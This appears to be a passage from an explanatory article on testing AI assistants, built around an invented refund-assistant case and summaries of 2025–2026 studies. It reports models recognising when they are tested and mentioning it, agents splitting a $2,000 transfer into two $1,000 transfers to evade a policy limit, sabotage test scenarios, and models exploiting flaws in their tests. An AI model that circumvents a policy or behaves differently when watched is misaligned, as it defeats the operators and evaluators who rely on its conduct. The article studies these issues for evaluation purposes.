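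The effect also seems to vary between models. In that experiment, deception by GPT-OSS-20B fell by only 2.7 points, which could easily be chance. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) found that test-like wording made the same model write longer and more cautious answers but had little consistent effect on their accuracy.

To separate clues in the format from clues in the task, Souly and colleagues took real coding tasks from their institute's use of an AI assistant and reran them in their simulator. When asked which of two transcripts came from a test, most models did no better than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. But the models still recognised the sabotage scenarios, which used the same simulator, so a realistic format does not stop models from noticing that a task is unusual.

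The retailer could do the same by running ordinary refund emails through its test system and asking the model which ones are real. If the model can't tell, the test system probably isn't what reveals the test, and any suspicion about the television email must come from the request.

Testers can also look for a model's remarks about being tested. In the sabotage study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before acting, versus 17.1% for the preview of Claude Opus 4.5. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) note in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* that an outside evaluator declined to assess one frontier model because it mentioned being tested so often.

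Answers that don't mention a test are harder to interpret. Heidari and colleagues compared signs of test awareness in the written answers of six open-weight models with a measure of test recognition based on the models' internal activity. The correlation was below 0.19 for every model, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, so there was little variation for the internal measure to predict. Still, testers shouldn't assume that a model believes a situation is real just because it doesn't say otherwise.

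### When a model can act on its decision

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, compared models that could only produce text to models that could also transfer money. A policy limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting a payment to get around the limit. In one example, a user asked for a $2,000 transfer. The model refused when it had no transfer tool, but made two $1,000 transfers when it had one.

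The study used two fairly old open-weight models and five kinds of prompt. These are the shares of runs with the tool in which each model broke the policy or tried to:

| Kind of prompt | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No added pressure | 63% | 0% |
| Transfer described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Arithmetic needed first | 82% | 57% |
| Claimed authority | 44% | 26% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% |

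Without the tool, Llama complied perfectly, but Mistral gave advice that broke the policy in up to 18% of runs, although the abstract reports perfect compliance for both models. The two conditions also measure different things, because a model without the tool can only break the policy in words. The large increase is good evidence that a test of written answers can miss dangerous actions, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the tool.

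Another of the study's conclusions, that safeguards hide many attempted violations, is doubtful. On the arithmetic prompts, Llama tried to break the policy in 82% of runs when the software blocked forbidden transfers, and succeeded in 41% when the software allowed them. Yu and colleagues cite this gap as evidence, but the software blocked nothing in the runs that produced the 41%, so safeguards can't explain why that figure is lower.

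These percentages are not rates for ordinary use, because Yu and colleagues designed the prompts to expose failures and used equal numbers of each kind. Mistral's average across the five kinds is about 35%, but it would be about 0.9% if 98% of real requests resembled the prompts without added pressure and the other 2% were divided equally among the remaining four kinds. The researchers say their rates are higher than those in routine use, which is plausible, but they did not measure routine use.

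In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) likewise describe reports of models exploiting flaws in their tests as examples from particular tasks and software, not estimates of how common the behaviour is. They also ask that claims about test recognition include their conditions, their scoring method and the number of cases behind each percentage.

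## Using the results to decide what to study next

Once the retailer knows why the refund assistant's decisions changed, it can choose a follow-up study that addresses the cause. For example, a better scoring program won't help if the assistant misreads dates, and collecting more emails won't help if people disagree about what the policy requires.

| Result | Next study | Example for the refund assistant |
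|---|---|---|
| The scoring program can't read many answers | Repair the scorer and rescore the saved replies | Accept JSON inside a code block, then recount the errors |
| The assistant misreads facts | Work on input handling | Extract the delivery date in a separate step |
| The assistant reads the facts correctly but chooses wrongly | Work on the decision step | Have ordinary code check the $500 limit before the 30-day limit |
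| Experts dispute the labels | Run an expert study | Ask several clerks to decide the same emails independently |
| Decisions are stable, and controls change them | Collect real external data | Label a random sample of emails from the inbox |
| Decisions are stable, but controls don't change them | Rebuild the test | Write new controls that clerks agree call for a different decision |

A control may fail to change the assistant's decision either because the edit did not change the correct decision or because the assistant is ignoring the facts. If clerks agree that a rebuilt control should be denied and the assistant still approves it, the fault is in the assistant, and the retailer should find out whether the assistant misread the date or misapplied the rule.

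Repairing the scorer usually takes little work, so it makes sense to do that first. The retailer should be slower to commit to an expensive project. In the invented test, the assistant apparently got 20 emails wrong after deciding the forms correctly. It misread 7 of them, which makes misreading the largest group, but with so few cases its true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 59%.

### Letting the patient answer

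Sometimes the next study has to change the test itself. In the triage dispute, models often told a patient to go to the emergency department if his ketone reading was high, but the test gave him no way to report it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for a study with scripted multi-turn conversations.

Such a study could give each case a fixed opening message and a fact sheet. Whoever plays the patient would answer the model's questions from the sheet, always in the same words, and say "I don't know" to anything the sheet doesn't cover. Two versions of a case could differ only in the ketone reading the patient gives when asked. Once it had the reading, the model would have to turn its conditional advice into a recommendation for that patient. If the model never asked about ketones, testers could record that as a separate fault.

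At the end of each conversation, testers could save the model's written recommendation and then ask the model to choose a letter. A mismatch between the recommendation and the letter would be better evidence of a scoring problem than a difference between separate conversations. Emergency physicians from outside both research teams would need to label each fact sheet in advance, on a scale that includes "today".

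A scripted study would still not give an error rate for ordinary use, because real patients misunderstand questions, leave things out and stop replying.

### Why the worst format looks worse than it is

Testers often try many formats and then study the one with the worst result. Because that result is partly bad luck, the format's measured error rate tends to be too high.

Suppose the retailer tries 20 email styles, each on a separate set of 200 requests. The styles' true error rates average 10%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Sampling adds random error with a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. If both kinds of variation roughly follow a bell curve, the worst-looking style will have a measured error rate of about 15.5% on average, but a true rate of only about 12.6%.

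More generally, let *x* be a style's measured error rate, μ the average over all styles, σ the standard deviation of the true rates and *s* the standard deviation of the sampling error. The expected true rate is

μ + [σ² / (σ² + *s*²)] × (*x* − μ).

The fraction is close to 1 when each style has a large test set, and close to 0 when the styles hardly differ.

If developers change the assistant's instructions to fix the problem and test the worst style again on new requests, the error rate for that style will probably fall by about 3 points even if the new instructions do nothing. The retailer should therefore run both the old and the new assistant on the new requests.

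### Discovery and confirmation

The usual remedy is to search for a weakness in one set of cases, the *discovery* set, and measure it in another, the *confirmation* set. In *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) developed a formal version of this method for comparing workflows, which are different ways of organising a model's work on a task. They search for mixes of tasks on which the best workflow loses its advantage, rather than for difficult formats, but both searches have the same problem.

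Their method begins by dividing the tasks at random, keeping all runs of a task together. On the discovery tasks, it compares the workflows and tries many rules for giving some kinds of task more weight. A rule may use only what is known before a run, such as the length of the goal or the tools required. In the simplest case, let *d*ᵢ be the difference in success rate between two workflows on task *i*, and *s*ᵢ the score that a rule gives the task. The weighted difference is

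Δ = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ / Σⱼ *s*ⱼ.

The method picks the rule that is expected to weaken the advantage most, freezes it and calculates Δ again on the confirmation tasks. The margins of error allow for the number of claims under test. Each claim then receives one of five statuses:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | The rule passed all the checks, and the confirmation tasks support the claim |
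| Not confirmed | The rule passed the checks, but the confirmation tasks don't support the claim |
| Failed discovery | No rule met the limits set in advance, such as a limit on how much weight a few tasks may carry |
| Failed feasibility | The chosen rule relied on too few confirmation tasks or broke another limit |
| Abstained | The researchers could estimate the effect, but the search chose quite different rules when they resampled the discovery tasks |

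Xu and colleagues applied this to 80 tasks from τ-bench, the set of customer-service tests that includes the airline tasks mentioned earlier. They used 40 tasks for discovery and 40 for confirmation, and ran each task twice with each of three workflows. With the model Qwen3-8B, a workflow that added planning and a verification step did best on the discovery tasks. It beat the basic workflow by 3.75 percentage points there, but the two scored the same on the confirmation tasks.

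The initial lead was only three extra successes in 80 runs. The standard error on the confirmation tasks was 7.9 points, so the true difference could plausibly be 15 points in either direction. The discovery result was too weak to justify choosing the more elaborate workflow, but the verification step may still be useful.

None of the ten planned claims about Qwen3-8B was confirmed. Two were marked "not confirmed" and eight "abstained". A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, also produced no confirmed claims on the same tasks. Both models were weak at these tasks. With Qwen3-8B, all three workflows failed in 104 of the 160 combinations of task and run, which left few chances to see a difference between them.

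The method can find a real weakness if there are enough data. In a simulation with 200 confirmation tasks and a planted weakness, it found and confirmed the weakness in 64.6% of trials. It does much worse with 40 tasks. In another simulation, with a real ten-point disadvantage and a rule that made the 40 tasks only as informative as 20 equally weighted ones, the more cautious of two statistical procedures confirmed the disadvantage 3.9% of the time. A "not confirmed" result therefore doesn't mean that two workflows are equally good.

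The statuses also help researchers plan the next study. Xu and colleagues recommend more independent tasks when a rule relies on too few, better descriptions of the tasks when the rule is unstable, and more data or a redesigned workflow when a claim is not confirmed. They warn that extra runs of the same tasks cannot replace new tasks, and advise against searching the confirmation results for another finding.

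The retailer could write 100 requests in all 20 email styles and pick the style with the most errors. To confirm the result, it could then write 100 different requests, each once as a form and once in that style. This second stage needs only 200 versions, compared with 2,000 in the first.

### A repair tested on selected cases

Selection can also exaggerate the benefit of a repair. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) worked on the decision step of an airline customer-service assistant. The airline's policy forbade certain actions, such as some cancellations, but the booking software carried them out anyway. In 78% of the assistant's failures, the final database was wrong but the software had reported no error.

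They added four *gates*, small programs that check a proposed action against the policy and the booking records before it happens. If the action breaks a rule, the gate blocks it and gives the assistant a reason. The assistant can then try something else.

The gates raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% across all 50 tasks, a gain of 12.4 points. In the same experiment, the gain was 30.0 points on eight tasks that the researchers had selected because this kind of failure was common in them. The average gain on the other 42 tasks must have been about 9 points. Reddy and colleagues use the 12.4-point gain as their headline result and treat the 30.0-point gain as an upper bound.

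The researchers repeated the experiment with 15 new random seeds and got a gain of 12.3 points. Luck in individual runs is therefore unlikely to explain the gain, but the result doesn't show that the gates would help with new tasks. The researchers wrote the gates from the policy and tested them on the same 50 tasks both times. They acknowledge that a cleaner test would freeze the gates and use tasks held back from development.

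The gates also varied in quality. Judged by the official solutions, the cancellation gate was right all 161 times it blocked an action, while the baggage gate was right only 2 of the 42 times it blocked one. A test of only forbidden requests would have missed the baggage gate's errors. If the retailer adds a gate that blocks refunds above $500 that bypass a clerk, its next test should include plenty of requests that deserve immediate approval.

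GPT-4o-mini is an old model, but the repair may still help newer ones. With GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. The researchers haven't repeated that experiment, and the 95% interval for the gain extends down to 0.4 points.

### Narrowing the claim when the external test is missing

After good results on reformatted cases, researchers should test on real external data, but they can't always get it. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (Nandakishore, 2026) shows how to adjust the conclusions when they can't. Laya is a small open-weight model that reads business documents, such as invoices and security alerts, and gives a probability for each permitted answer to a question. A company could accept its confident answers and escalate the rest.

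Laya did fairly well on simple format changes. Lowercasing the text and removing punctuation changed 1.7% of its decisions, and reordering the options changed 6.75%. When Nandakishore removed the most important field from the documents, 49% to 66% of decisions changed, depending on the type of work. Laya was therefore responding to content, and the next step was to test it on outside data.

The original plan included 120 independently collected cases labelled by human annotators. No annotators were available, so the study went ahead without this data, a decision recorded in the preregistration, the plan fixed before the main analysis. Two of the 24 planned significance tests needed the labelled cases. Nandakishore reported these two as not carried out and still corrected the other results for 24 tests, so that dropping the two didn't make it easier for the rest to pass.

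In place of the missing test, Nandakishore ran an exploratory one in which Laya judged whether each of 120 claims about 24 invented documents had support in the text. Laya was 61.7% accurate, compared with 85.8% on the original benchmark's yes-or-no questions. The *AUROC*, another name for the AUC described earlier, is the most important measure for escalation. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

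On the new claims, the AUROC was 0.589, with a 95% interval from 0.495 to 0.683, so Laya's confidence may have contained no useful information about its errors. The AUROC on the original benchmark was 0.758. For the new claims, every confidence threshold on the study's preset list either rejected all answers or left an error rate above 10% among the accepted ones.

This fall is a warning sign, but it doesn't measure how Laya would perform in a real company. The study's author wrote the external-style documents, and checking claims is a different task from those in the benchmark. Laya also relied on a search program that sometimes missed the relevant passages. Any of these differences could explain part of the fall.

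Nandakishore therefore limits the study's main conclusions to the original benchmark, a set of artificial cases labelled by another language model. Nandakishore writes that nothing in the paper justifies using Laya to verify claims or using it on any kind of data it wasn't fine-tuned for.

Even within the benchmark, one result was weaker than it first appeared. On 200 cases, Nandakishore adjusted Laya's confidence scores and chose a threshold at which 9.2% of accepted decisions were wrong. On 200 other cases, the same threshold gave an error rate of 14.0%. The first rate was too low because Nandakishore had used the same cases to adjust the scores and choose the threshold, not because the second set was harder. Nandakishore recommends using separate cases for those two steps, or choosing a threshold at which the upper confidence limit on the error rate meets the target.

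### Testing a repair on new formats

A repair can work for the formats that developers used to create it and fail for others. Suppose the retailer improves its assistant with examples of emails and chat messages. To find out whether the repair helps more widely, it should keep some requests and some formats, such as letters and notes from phone calls, out of the repair data:

| | Emails and chats | Letters and phone notes |
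|---|---|---|
| **Requests used in the repair** | Did the repair work at all? | Does it carry over to new formats? |
| **New requests** | Does it carry over to new requests? | Does it carry over to both at once? |

The retailer should test the assistant before and after the repair in all four cells and on the original forms, and include decision-changing controls in every test. The held-out formats need to differ substantially from those used to make the repair. For example, an email with a new signature doesn't count as a new format. If there are only a few formats, the retailer can leave out each one in turn, make the repair using the others and test it on the one left out.

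It also helps to compare the repair with extra training on the old format. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*. They rewrote 11,842 exam questions as multiple-choice, true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, with three wordings in each format. They fine-tuned GLM4-9B on some questions and tested it on others. A question counted as solved in a format if the model got at least two of the three wordings right.

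| Training | Solved in all four formats | Multiple choice | True or false | Fill in the blank | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.1% | 47.7% | 62.6% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Multiple choice only | 12.1% | 53.2% | 63.5% | 22.6% | 26.6% |
| All formats for a random 30% of questions | 17.0% | 51.6% | 73.9% | 28.0% | 30.7% |
| All formats for every question | 19.6% | 52.7% | 77.5% | 32.5% | 34.2% |

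The multiple-choice training set had as many examples as the 30% set, so the amount of training can't explain the difference in results, and variety evidently helped. But the models trained on all four formats were tested only on new questions in those formats. Only the multiple-choice model was tested on formats missing from its fine-tuning data, and it gained 1 point on true-or-false questions, lost 2 on fill-in-the-blank questions and stayed level on open ones. Training a model on three formats and testing it on the fourth would directly test whether variety helps with new formats.

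Liu and colleagues also tested on BIG-Bench Hard, a separate collection of difficult questions, and most of the benefit did not carry over, even in familiar formats. Training on every question in all formats had raised accuracy by 7.6 points on their own open questions, but by only 1.2 points on those in BIG-Bench Hard. The gain on true-or-false questions fell from 14.9 points to 0.1.

Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), examines how a model trains on several wordings at once. For each wording, training calculates a *gradient*, the direction and size of the change to make to each of the model's parameters. For 57% of the parameters, the gradients from at least two wordings pointed in opposite directions. Averaging the gradients, the usual approach, cancelled out about a fifth of their size.

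The thesis proposes a method, Prompt-TIES, to reduce this conflict. For each wording, it discards the smallest 20% of the proposed changes. Then, for each parameter, it finds the direction with the larger total change and averages only the changes in that direction. A variant, Prompt-DARE, discards changes at random instead of by size.

Sadrieh trained four models on 48 data sets and tested them on 11 others, which had their own tasks and templates. The main measure was how much a model's score on the same example varied between templates. The new methods nearly halved this variance, with little loss of accuracy, in the two smallest models, which had roughly a billion parameters or fewer and were the only ones to have all their parameters retrained. Ordinary training on several wordings produced the highest accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variance. A method that penalised different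 outputs for different wordings made models more consistent only on data like the training data, which is a good reason to test any repair on other kinds of data too.

The thesis's 11 test sets differ from the training data in both task and wording, so the results provide evidence for the bottom-right cell of the retailer's table but don't show the effect of either change alone. All of the thesis's templates are written instructions for a language model, so the results provide little evidence about a switch from forms to letters.

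Another finding in the thesis affects which repairs are worth trying. Sadrieh measured how much of the variation between templates came from some being better than others overall. Let *L* be the gap between the best and worst template for each example, averaged over the examples, and *G* the gap between the best and worst template's average scores. The share that a fixed ranking of templates can't explain is

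1 − *G*/*L*,

which averaged 54% over the test sets and models. In the invented refund test, accuracy differed by 3 points between forms and emails, but 17% of requests were right in only one of them. The share is therefore 1 − 3/17, or 82%. Telling every customer to use the better format would fix some of those errors and introduce almost as many others.

A retailer that rents its model can't change how the gradients are combined, but it could have one program extract the price, date and condition from any message, and another apply the policy to those facts. The second program would then receive the same input whatever the original format, and the retailer would only need to check that the extraction still works on letters and phone notes.
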